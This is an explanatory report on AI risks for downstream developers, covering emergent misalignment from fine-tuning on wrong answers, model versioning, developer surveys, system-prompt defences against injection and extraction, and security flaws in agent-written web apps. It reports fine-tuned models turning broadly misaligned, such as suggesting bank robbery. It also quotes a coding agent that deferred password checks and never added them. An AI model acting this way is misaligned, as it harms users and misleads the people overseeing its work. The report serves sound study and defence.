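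Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so skimming training data is not a reliable way to catch harmful examples.

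Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to erosion of the model's existing safety training. However, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that grew stronger after training on wrong answers and corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the bad examples make the model more likely to answer any question as a bad character would.

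Nadaf found a similar structure in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but kept the model from learning the behaviour in the examples, so it isn't yet a practical remedy. Nadaf's results also weaken the case that the apparent intention behind the examples is decisive. In ordinary answers, the versions trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the same code presented as teaching material, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found.

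The effect also varies by model and question. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced the effect only in versions specialised for programming. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

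A software company might train a model on insecure code by accident if it fine-tunes the model on its own old code. The risk of broad misalignment is probably smaller than the laboratory results suggest. When OpenAI's researchers trained on data that people had written, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They could also reverse the effect of insecure code with about 200 good examples. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the company might miss it because it would probably test its coding assistant only on code.

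### What providers still allow

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never used it have been unable to start, and OpenAI will accept no new jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which will be soon for many customers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only three models that customers can train on example replies, all from the GPT-4.1 family. One was due to shut down in October 2026, and the other two will shut down on January 14.

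Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example. Microsoft has extended GPT-4o fine-tuning on Azure for current customers, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. On Azure, Microsoft also screens the training data and rejects a job if it finds content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Screening the data would not have stopped the safety losses that Qi and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on harmless examples, but tests on the finished model might have,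 and these tests also protect developers who have never heard of the problem.

OpenAI's safety checks can go wrong. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's check earlier now failed with the same settings. A forum reply attributed this to a fault that OpenAI had since fixed. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests for their intended use. With an open-weight model, the tests run by whoever fine-tunes it may be the only ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that the original developer could foresee the risks of every modification.

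### Fixed versions, aliases and retirement

Every request to a provider includes a model name. Some names refer to a fixed version, while others are *aliases* that the provider can point to a newer one. Examples from Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* and Google's naming rules show that the difference is easy to miss.

| Name in the application's code | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One fixed version |
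| claude-sonnet-4-5 | An alias for the most recent dated version of Sonnet 4.5 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | A stable version that "usually" doesn't change |
| gemini-flash-latest | An alias that Google moves to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email |

The first two names look alike because Anthropic changed its naming system with the 4.6 models. A fixed version keeps the same parameters, but Anthropic may update the software around the model, including its safety classifiers, and this occasionally changes behaviour slightly.

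Fixed versions also expire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice, after which requests to the old model fail. The notice period for Claude Opus 4.5 is exactly 60 days, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. Going by the dates in their full names, Opus 4.1 lasted a year and Sonnet 4.5 fourteen months, so developers who fix a version should expect to move about once a year. Dates may differ at resellers such as Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own schedule for Claude models. Anthropic tells customers on any cloud platform to look up their dates instead of waiting for an email. According to Google's *model versions*, applications on Google Cloud will also normally get an error once their model has retired.

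When a provider retires a model, switching is harder for a company that has fine-tuned it, because the fine-tuning doesn't transfer to the replacement. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a developer whose service ran on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model faced a shutdown in June 2026, and no Gemini 3 model could yet be fine-tuned.

The recommended replacement can change too. In August, OpenAI advised users of GPT-5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer who promptly followed the earlier advice would have tested a replacement that OpenAI later stopped recommending.

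Some incompatibilities are obvious because they produce an error, unlike changes in what the model writes. For example, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, so code that lowers the temperature will stop working.

### What the prompt leaves out

A prompt can fail on a new model because it left out requirements that the old model happened to meet anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often this happens. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of its task's requirements, and the selection rotated so that the researchers could compare results for the same requirement with and without an instruction. A script or a language model checked the outputs, and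 the language model's judgements agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out reduced the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average. However, in 41.1% of cases the models still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They were best at guessing rules about format (70.7%) and worst at guessing rules that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. For the shop, a situational rule might be to tell customers that opened food can't be returned. A developer who tries a few ordinary questions is unlikely to trigger that rule.

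The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When the model changed, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. At that rate, a prompt with 20 unstated requirements would have about one such drop per update. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write text that was easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A shop's replies could therefore stop including its support number even though nobody had edited the prompt.

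Writing every requirement into the prompt does not fully solve the problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 3.3 79.7%. Newer models probably handle long prompts better. The rates are a rough guide to what a real development team would see, because the prompts were artificial and the researchers did not study developers at work.

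Finding the missing requirements depends more on knowing the business than machine learning. The person who handles returns, for example, can list what a good reply must contain. But a newcomer to machine learning may not know that a model can meet a requirement for months and then stop meeting it.

### What a non-specialist can do

The shop has little reason to fine-tune. A few sentences and sample replies in the system prompt can set the tone, and when the returns policy changes, the developer can edit one line instead of preparing new training data. Even OpenAI's guide recommends fine-tuning only after setting up tests. A developer who fine-tunes anyway should keep the recommended settings and test the resulting model on harmful requests and unrelated questions as well as the shop's usual business.

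The developer should also specify a fixed model version by name and put its retirement date in a calendar. OpenAI provides a model's shutdown date through its API, so a few lines of code could send a reminder. Newer models tend to resist prompt injection better, which is a reason to switch before the old version's last day.

Before switching, the developer can run a saved set of test conversations on both models and compare the replies. The set should include real customer questions with the personal details removed, requests the chatbot ought to refuse, and rare situations the staff remember. The developer needs to check each reply against everything the shop wants, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Because replies vary, the developer should run the set several times. Anthropic's 60 days should be plenty if the test set already exists.

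## What integrators know and do

An ordinary programmer can cap refunds in code, keep the model version fixed and save a set of test conversations. Whether integrators do these things depends on what they know and whether they have the time and a reason to act on it. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, asked developers about their concerns, habits and obstacles.

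### Concerns and incidents

The researchers interviewed 18 people who build software on pre-trained models, recruiting 13 through Hugging Face and five through their own contacts. They analysed 16 of the interviews because two people gave no useful answers. They then wrote a questionnaire based on the topics that came up, and 86 developers completed it through Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. They also sorted the 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by the concerns the interviewees had raised.

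The table shows how important the 86 respondents considered each concern, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how often it appeared in the incidents. One incident can involve several concerns.

| Concern | Average importance | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, private or unsuitable material in fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Similar material in the model's original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
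| Unsafe storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use, including relying on the software too much | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The concerns' order of importance is almost the reverse of their order of frequency. The three concerns rated most important appeared in at most about 10% of incidents, while unintended use ranked last in importance and third in frequency. A typical case of unintended use was an employer letting software decide whom to lay off, with nobody checking its decisions. A customer who asks the shop's chatbot whether a sparking kettle is safe is also relying on it for something its developer may never have planned for.

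However, the mismatch is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it looks. Even unintended use was very or extremely important to 81% of respondents, so concern was high about everything. The database relies on public submissions and news coverage, which rarely reveal what was in a model's training data. It also covers different products from the ones respondents work on. Computer vision, which includes the cameras of self-driving cars, played a part in 43% of the incidents but only 15% of respondents' projects.

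### What developers say they do

Respondents also rated how often they took eight kinds of precaution, from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority). The averages were all between 2.86 and 3.25. Checking data quality (3.25) and following secure development practices (3.24) were the most common. Collecting users' feedback about safety was the least common, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. This is a serious omission because users often find faults that developers miss, including more than half of the defects that Shao and colleagues counted.

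Developers tested more often for bad behaviour by the model (3.22) than for misuse of the product (2.94). Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested for safety in some way, but the quality varied. Some combined automated measures with human review, while one team picked a few questions at random and looked at the answers. Developers may overstate their testing, since Dai and colleagues found tests against hostile inputs in very few open-source agents.

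Some interviewees took more precautions. One, who builds products for banks, masks customers' personal details before the model receives them. Another gets a notification for every prompt users send. But eight trusted that the companies supplying their models had dealt with safety, and one described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures.

Gao and colleagues omitted from their questionnaire any precaution that fewer than half of the interviewees had mentioned. Seven interviewees mentioned filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and seven mentioned monitoring the model after launch, so the survey figures don't show how often developers do either. The shop's developer has to make decisions about both.

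### Which obstacles they report

The respondents then rated 11 possible obstacles on a scale where 5 meant strong agreement. Lack of staff and poor documentation scored highest, both at 4.26, followed by a gap in technical knowledge at 4.21, which 86% agreed was a problem. Lack of money and time averaged 4.00. Having to trade performance against safety scored lowest, at 3.72.

With only 86 respondents, a difference of 0.05 is too small to mean anything. People also tend to agree with statements in questionnaires, and these respondents agreed with nearly all of them. The answers therefore give about equal support to the view that integrators lack knowledge and the view that they lack staff. Poor documentation is mostly a problem for the model's maker to solve. One interviewee complained that published test results often don't match the tasks that matter to a project.

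Gao and colleagues put more weight on knowledge. They argue that researchers have already found remedies for many of these failures, that developers struggle to keep up with them, and that a practical checklist would help. Their example is the employer that let software choose whom to lay off, when it could have followed an existing standard and had a person review the decisions. The example shows that a remedy was known, but it is weak evidence that ignorance was the problem. An employer doesn't need machine-learning training to realise that someone could check a list of names, and this one may have skipped the check to save money.

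The study also leaves out the people whose knowledge is most in doubt. Gao and colleagues excluded anyone who lacked experience in deep learning (the kind of machine learning behind current models), software engineering or building AI software, so the shop's web developer could not have taken part. Nearly half of the respondents had only one or two years of deep-learning experience, so they were not all experts.

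Developers without that background presumably know less about how models fail. They might still report a smaller knowledge gap, because people who have never heard of prompt injection don't realize they need to learn about it. Their concerns would probably differ too, because several of the highest-rated concerns were about training data, which the shop's developer never handles.

### Beginners writing prompts

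Research on real beginners is older and smaller. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design a chatbot by writing prompts. Participants used BotDesigner, a tool that let them test a prompt systematically.

All the participants got the chatbot to do at least some of what they wanted, according to a summary by Chuniversiteit, a website about software research. But they worked by trial and error, often changing the prompt without understanding what had gone wrong, and nobody used the systematic tests. Chuniversiteit compares this to earlier findings that office workers and others who write small programs for themselves tend to be overconfident about whether their programs work.

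Current models follow instructions far better, so beginners now need less skill to get a good first reply. That could make them test even less, since a developer who sees five good replies has less reason to look for a bad one. The unused tests also show the risk of relying on optional tools. A provider that wants beginners to test their prompts would probably do better to run some tests automatically and show the results, much as OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model by default.

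### Experts who leave it to someone else

Expertise doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on a risk. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies and universities and in open-source projects. All had AI expertise, and many had graduate degrees related to machine learning. They readily acknowledged that AI systems could cause harm, but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the supply chain should deal with it.

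One engineer had assembled demonstrations of machine translation from existing open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the framework, because other people had built it. He also didn't think dealing with biased translations was his job, because his demonstration wasn't the final product. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Another interviewee led development at a company that makes virtual-reality software for military customers. He was glad to have managers between the engineers and the users, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

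Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into parts that programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable and lets a web developer add a payment service in an afternoon, but it also encourages programmers to think of harm as belonging to another part. The interviewees seldom sounded as if they were making excuses, and the translation engineer even apologised that his project was too simple to be useful for research on ethics.

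These interviews suggest that more training would not be enough, since highly trained people still left the problem to others. But they also show why the integrator's knowledge matters. The translation engineer could leave bias to the next person only by assuming that person was a specialist. If the next person is a web developer who picked the demonstration because it was fast, nobody deals with the problem. Interviewees also believed that control over harm increases as a product gets closer to a particular use, and the integrator is often the last developer before the user.

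The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and many of the interviewees made tools and components for other developers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the same difficulty and calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and poor records make it hard to find where a failure began.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business may not know about the risks in an AI system that it buys:

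- Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
- A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk.
- The risk may arise only when parts from several suppliers work together.

Training would help the shop's developer mainly with the last of these, because a trained developer would know to test the model, the plugin and the refund tool together. The developer still wouldn't know what a supplier has kept secret or hasn't discovered.

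### What British businesses report

Official surveys reach many more businesses, including very small ones, but they ask about using AI in general. A recent example is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. It covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, interviewed between August and December 2025.

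Among the businesses, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of these businesses, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Charities gave similar answers.

These figures cover both an accountant whose staff ask ChatGPT to reword letters and a shop that lets a model pay refunds. The accountant may need little more than a rule about confidential data. The figures also include businesses that were only considering AI, which had less reason to have precautions in place. The 24% therefore doesn't show how many integrators take precautions, and the rate among those who build their own applications could be much higher.

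In an earlier government survey of businesses that used AI or planned to, 47% had no cybersecurity practices specifically for AI, although 90% had at least one general arrangement for governing or managing cybersecurity risks (IFF Research, 2025). Many businesses had evidently not extended their general security arrangements to AI. The two surveys differ in their samples and wording, so they can't show whether practice has improved.

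In the earlier survey, businesses with no specific practices also gave their reasons. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it, and the same share said they did not use AI for anything sensitive. If those answers are accurate, ignorance was one of several reasons, but not the main one. The answers probably understate ignorance, though, because a manager who wrongly believed that a chatbot handled nothing sensitive would have given the second answer.

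The interviewers also asked businesses whether they expected any specific security requirements or features in AI companies' models and systems, and 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Customers who don't know what to expect are unlikely to compare providers on security, which weakens the commercial pressure on providers to offer safe defaults.

The UK government's *UK business data survey 2026* gives a more favourable impression, with only 17% of the businesses using AI having no policy on it. But a policy may be informal, and even among large businesses only 56% had a formal written one. Even a written policy may not make a business's own application safe. The shop could forbid staff to paste customers' addresses into ChatGPT while its own chatbot gave those addresses to strangers.

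Industry surveys tend to find more AI use, partly because they reach different companies. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,993 companies in mid-2025 and found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. In the British survey, 45% of businesses said that AI was not relevant to them.

### What companies publish about their agents

Public documents provide a check on what developers say about themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what was publicly known at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents. It recorded 45 kinds of information on each, eight of them about safety. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to make corrections, but only four companies responded substantively.

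The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. For 25 of the 30 agents, the company had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Companies had published capability scores for nine agents, but many of these nine had no published safety results. Those companies were able to test an agent and publish the results, so a lack of technical skill is a poor explanation for the missing safety results.

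A company may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private, so missing documents don't prove that the work wasn't done. The researchers didn't test the products themselves. The sample also consists of prominent products, many from companies worth at least $1 billion and several from the model providers, so the Index can't show whether small integrators publish even less, though they probably do.

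Information was missing for 44% of the safety entries on chat products, 60% on agents that operate a web browser and 66% on business platforms where customers assemble their own agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight entries, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in just one.

The business platforms matter most here because they produce new integrators by letting employees build agents by filling in a form. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer products usually have protections built in, whereas platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer them as optional modules. The decision to use them then falls to an office worker who may know less about models than anyone else involved.

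HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for sales and marketing teams, requires a person to approve its agents' actions unless the customer changes that setting, which is a sensible default for beginners. The agents work mainly inside the company's own databases, which limits the damage they can do elsewhere. But agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot has paid a security firm to attack the product but has not published the method or results.

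Staufer and colleagues observe that neither side has a full view of such an agent, because the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Even a well-trained customer would have to decide whether to trust Breeze without seeing the test results.

### What companies write in system prompts

System prompts show what companies tell their models to do. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 of them from 62 companies. People had extracted or reconstructed most of the prompts without the companies' permission, so some may be incomplete or altered.

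A program that sorted the text by subject assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy. Of the 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "never" or "critical", 639 were about using tools and 56 were about harmful content.

The small share of prompt text devoted to safety doesn't show that integrators neglect it. Of the 407 prompts, 210 belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which know their models better than anyone. They have less need to forbid harmful content in a prompt because they also train the models to refuse it. The share is also small partly because the prompts are long. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts published by Anthropic with longer leaked versions. Safety policy took up about 35% of the published versions and 9% of the leaked ones, but the leaked versions averaged more than six times the length, so they contained more words about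 safety, roughly 1,800 compared with 1,100.

The sorting was also rough, with the program choosing the right category for 35 of the 48 passages checked. The category of harmful content leaves out much of what matters in an application. For example, an instruction never to refund another customer's order would count as a rule about tools, although it protects customers more than a ban on swearing does.

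The counts by company are more informative about integrators, because OpenAI and Anthropic no longer dominate them. In a representative selection covering all 62 companies, 27 had no wording against prompt injection or attempts to extract the prompt. Another 20 relied only on telling the model to keep its instructions secret, which is a weak defence, and the leaked prompts are evidence of how often it fails. Only seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combined three or more techniques, such as ranking the sources of instructions and marking outside text as data.

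This pattern fits the claim that providers know things integrators don't. It doesn't prove the claim, because a company may have put its protections in code, where they work better and wouldn't appear in a leaked prompt.

### Whether teaching helps

The most relevant experiment tested Farsight, a teaching tool that Zijie Wang and colleagues described in 2024. Farsight reads the prompt a developer is writing and displays news stories about related AI failures. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the product, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. The developer can edit these suggestions.

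In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying possible harms on their own after using Farsight. They also found it more useful than existing resources, and their comments suggest it made them think more about users and about less immediate harms. This is encouraging because unintended use was the concern that Gao and colleagues' respondents rated lowest. Farsight also reaches developers while they are working, so they don't have to look for a guide.

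However, the researchers measured whether people could name harms, not whether they built safer products. A developer at the shop might use Farsight, realise that the chatbot could refund the wrong person, and then only write "never refund the wrong person" in the system prompt, which is weak protection. Gao and colleagues' respondents were highly aware of most risks, but their precautions varied a great deal.

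In a better trial, trained and untrained developers would build the same shop chatbot and researchers would then attack the results, much as they have already studied how programmers store passwords. The trial wouldn't have to be large. If 40% of untrained developers put the refund cap in code and training raised this to 70%, about 42 developers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving half of each group a tight deadline would also show how much of the benefit remains under ordinary working conditions, though that comparison would need more people.

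Teaching also has to reach the people who need it. Only 1% of the businesses in the British survey named the National Cyber Security Centre as a source of security advice, although it publishes some of the clearest guidance on prompt injection. The most common source was external IT consultants and providers, named by 27%. Training these consultants might therefore reach more small businesses than publishing another guide, and each could apply the lesson for many clients.

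Even then, the person who understands a risk may not be the one who decides. An interviewee at a medium-sized business told researchers for DSIT and the Home Office that its new customer database lacked multi-factor authentication, the extra login step that protects an account if someone steals its password. The interviewee had pointed this out during the rollout, but the company adopted the database anyway. A small technology firm, by contrast, was looking into a government-backed security certificate "purely because clients are asking for it".

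## Applications written by coding agents

The shop's developer may not know how to program. With *vibe coding*, a person can describe an application in ordinary language to a coding agent, which writes the code, sets up the database and helps put the application online. A shop owner without a web developer could get a support chatbot this way, and the agent would decide how the order lookup verifies the user's identity.

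### Who writes the code now

Professional developers also delegate much of their coding to agents. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 of them between May and July 2026. JetBrains Research's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), also from JetBrains Research, reports that developers said agents alone had written an average of about 47% of their previous month's code. This figure is rough, because respondents chose from broad ranges and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Only about 22% of developers left more than 80% of their code to agents.

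No comparable survey counts the people who build applications without knowing how to program, but the number of new applications gives some idea. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that new releases in Apple's App Store doubled to about 560,000 in the first half of 2026 (The Star, *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?*, 2026). Mawson's *AI app boom exposes cracks in the code* (2026) puts the total at nearly 1.3 million with Google Play included. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* identifies vibe coding as the likely cause. But MacStories' *App Store Chaos* notes that App Store downloads grew only 2% in the same half-year, so many of the new apps probably have few users.

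These counts leave out websites, which make up most of the vibe-coded applications that researchers have collected. Many of these applications don't contain an AI model once finished. Their flaws are still relevant because a chatbot's lookup and refund tools need the same access checks as any other web application.

### An audit of 200 live applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) searched GitHub for traces left by two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and Lovable. Lovable reported more than eight million users and 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. The table shows how the researchers narrowed the results.

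| Stage of selection | Applications left |
|---|---|
| Code contains traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Documented application of reasonable size | 38,078 |
| AI started the project and wrote at least 90% of it | 9,041 |
| Web application | 8,695 |
| Live on the internet | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

Each of the 200 applications went through four automated audits, two using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two using GPT-5.3-Codex. The audits produced 11,150 reports covering 2,125 distinct suspected flaws. Another agent traced each suspected flaw through the code, tried to construct a harmless attack on the live site, and rejected all but 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked these independently and agreed that attackers could exploit 1,186 of them. To test for missed flaws, two outside experts audited 20 applications without seeing the results and found nothing new.

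The researchers found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). The affected applications had a median of six flaws. About two-thirds of all flaws were of high or critical severity.

The most common flaw was *broken access control*, which lets people see or change things they have no right to. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large amount of customer information. Injection, in which an application runs a visitor's text as code or as a database command, affected 54%. Failures to check who was logging in affected 51.5%. In one application, the agent left a note to add password checks later, followed by "For now, just log them in." It never added the checks, so anybody who typed a registered email address could log in.

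Deng and colleagues also traced each flaw to a cause. They attributed 55.5% to necessary security rules that the user's request had not spelled out, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 14.7% came from designs meant only for a demonstration, and 9.3% from protection that the agent had added in one place but not in others. Only 0.8% followed from an insecure instruction, although such instructions often leave no trace in the code.

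The large share of unstated rules fits the bottleneck claim, since an experienced developer would probably have stated them or noticed they were missing. But the researchers inferred the causes from the code and its history, without asking the people who built the applications.

### Nine in ten of what?

Researchers audited 200 applications from a collection of 9,041 AI-generated applications and found at least one vulnerability in nine in ten of those 200. Mawson incorrectly reported the result as nine in ten of more than 9,000. An earlier version of the collection was larger, and the title of a blog post about it, *The Insecurity of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), refers to what 10,517 applications reveal.

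The 200 were a random sample of the 984 live web applications, so the result should hold for all 984, within about four percentage points. It may not hold for the other applications, most of which are not online for anyone to attack, or for commercial products whose code is private. An application with one minor flaw counts the same toward the 91% as one that exposes its whole database.

### Comparison with human programmers

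The study had no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues list industry figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks web security, in which 3.74% of applications had broken access control. They warn against comparing this directly with their 64%, because the methods differ. Four AI audits would probably have found more flaws in human-written applications than the industry figures show.

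Two other studies compare human and AI code, though not whole applications. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, collected code whose comments credited an AI tool and matched it with older human-written code from the same projects. A scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. High-risk alerts were almost equally common, at 0.514 and 0.52. Developers had chosen and often edited the AI code before adding it to their projects, so the result mainly describes AI used under a programmer's supervision.

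Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, tested models without that supervision by having them write their own versions of human-written functions from descriptions. A scanner found security weaknesses in 8.0% of ChatGPT's Python functions and 5.6% of the human ones. In C, the human code had more of the severe weaknesses. Most of the models were several generations old.

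Earlier experiments with programmers also produced mixed results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) describes one in which people with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, and another that found no significant difference.

AI code therefore seems to be about as secure as human code when a programmer reviews it, and in some languages less secure when nobody does. But a shop owner who can't program would otherwise have hired a developer, installed a ready-made plugin or gone without the chatbot. Even if agents are no worse than human programmers, doubling the number of applications would roughly double the number of flaws, and more of the owners would be unable to fix them.

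### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post, comment and vote while people watch. Its founder said he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The site became popular in January 2026, and researchers at the security company Wiz browsed it as any visitor would. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, they had access to the entire database within minutes.

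Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service. A visitor's browser needs a key to communicate with a Supabase database, so the key is in the web page's code, where anyone can read it. This is normally safe because *row-level security* rules limit which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read or change any record.

The researchers could read 1.5 million API tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account. They could also read 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys. They could edit any post on the site, and an attacker with the same access could have carried out prompt injection by planting instructions in posts that thousands of agents would read.

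The repair took just over three hours from the first message.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 21:48 | The researchers contact Moltbook's maintainer |
| 22:06 | They report that the table of agents is open |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| February 1, 00:13 | It closes private messages, votes and other tables |
| 00:31 | The researchers find that strangers can still edit posts |
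| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 00:50 | The researchers find more open tables, one with 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

Wiz traces the exposure to a single Supabase setting, but closing everything took four rounds of fixes, with outside experts checking after each one. Without those checks, the founder might have stopped after the first round.

Several parties could have prevented the problem or noticed it earlier. The founder could have requested a few records without logging in, if he had known to try. The coding agent could have written the access rules when it created the tables, and the hosting company could have scanned for databases that lacked them. An official vulnerability record from 2025 had already described inadequate row-level security in sites that Lovable had generated. A second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found Moltbook's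 open database independently.

The leak happened because the founder lacked knowledge of databases. Any web developer familiar with Supabase could have prevented it without knowing how a machine-learning model works.

Other applications are exposed because their builders never change a privacy setting. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the security company RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items on Lovable, Replit and similar platforms. About 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive company information such as medical records, financial data and customer service conversations. RedAccess's chief executive said the applications were public by default. Many of the 380,000 were presumably meant to be public, but a private default would have protected the rest.

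### Whether the agent supplies the expertise

A coding agent's model has been trained on far more material about web security than a shop's developer is likely to have read. The hope is that the agent will therefore add the safeguards that an inexperienced developer doesn't know to ask for.

Deng and colleagues tested this with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They chose 70 of the flaws from their audit, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature. None of the requests mentioned the flaw. They ran each task three times under eight conditions and checked whether the flaw came back.

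| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model (Terra) | 25.7% |
| Same request, weaker model (Luna) | 39.5% |
| Same request, stronger model (Sol) | 26.2% |
| Terra, also told to make the code ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra with an added set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, also told to write well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Terra, also told to review its changes | 23.8% |
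| Terra with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Given the short request, the agent often added protection it hadn't been asked for. When the original flaw had come from breaking an unstated rule, Terra broke that rule again in 24% of runs and avoided the flaw in the rest. An application has to follow many such rules, and the researchers checked for only one flaw at a time, so this result doesn't mean that 76% of Terra's applications would be secure.

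Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate and requires no knowledge of security. The model could evidently follow many of the rules but didn't always do so. A company that sells a coding agent could therefore add this request, or the security instructions, to every task by default. Choosing the strongest model instead made no difference to the rate.

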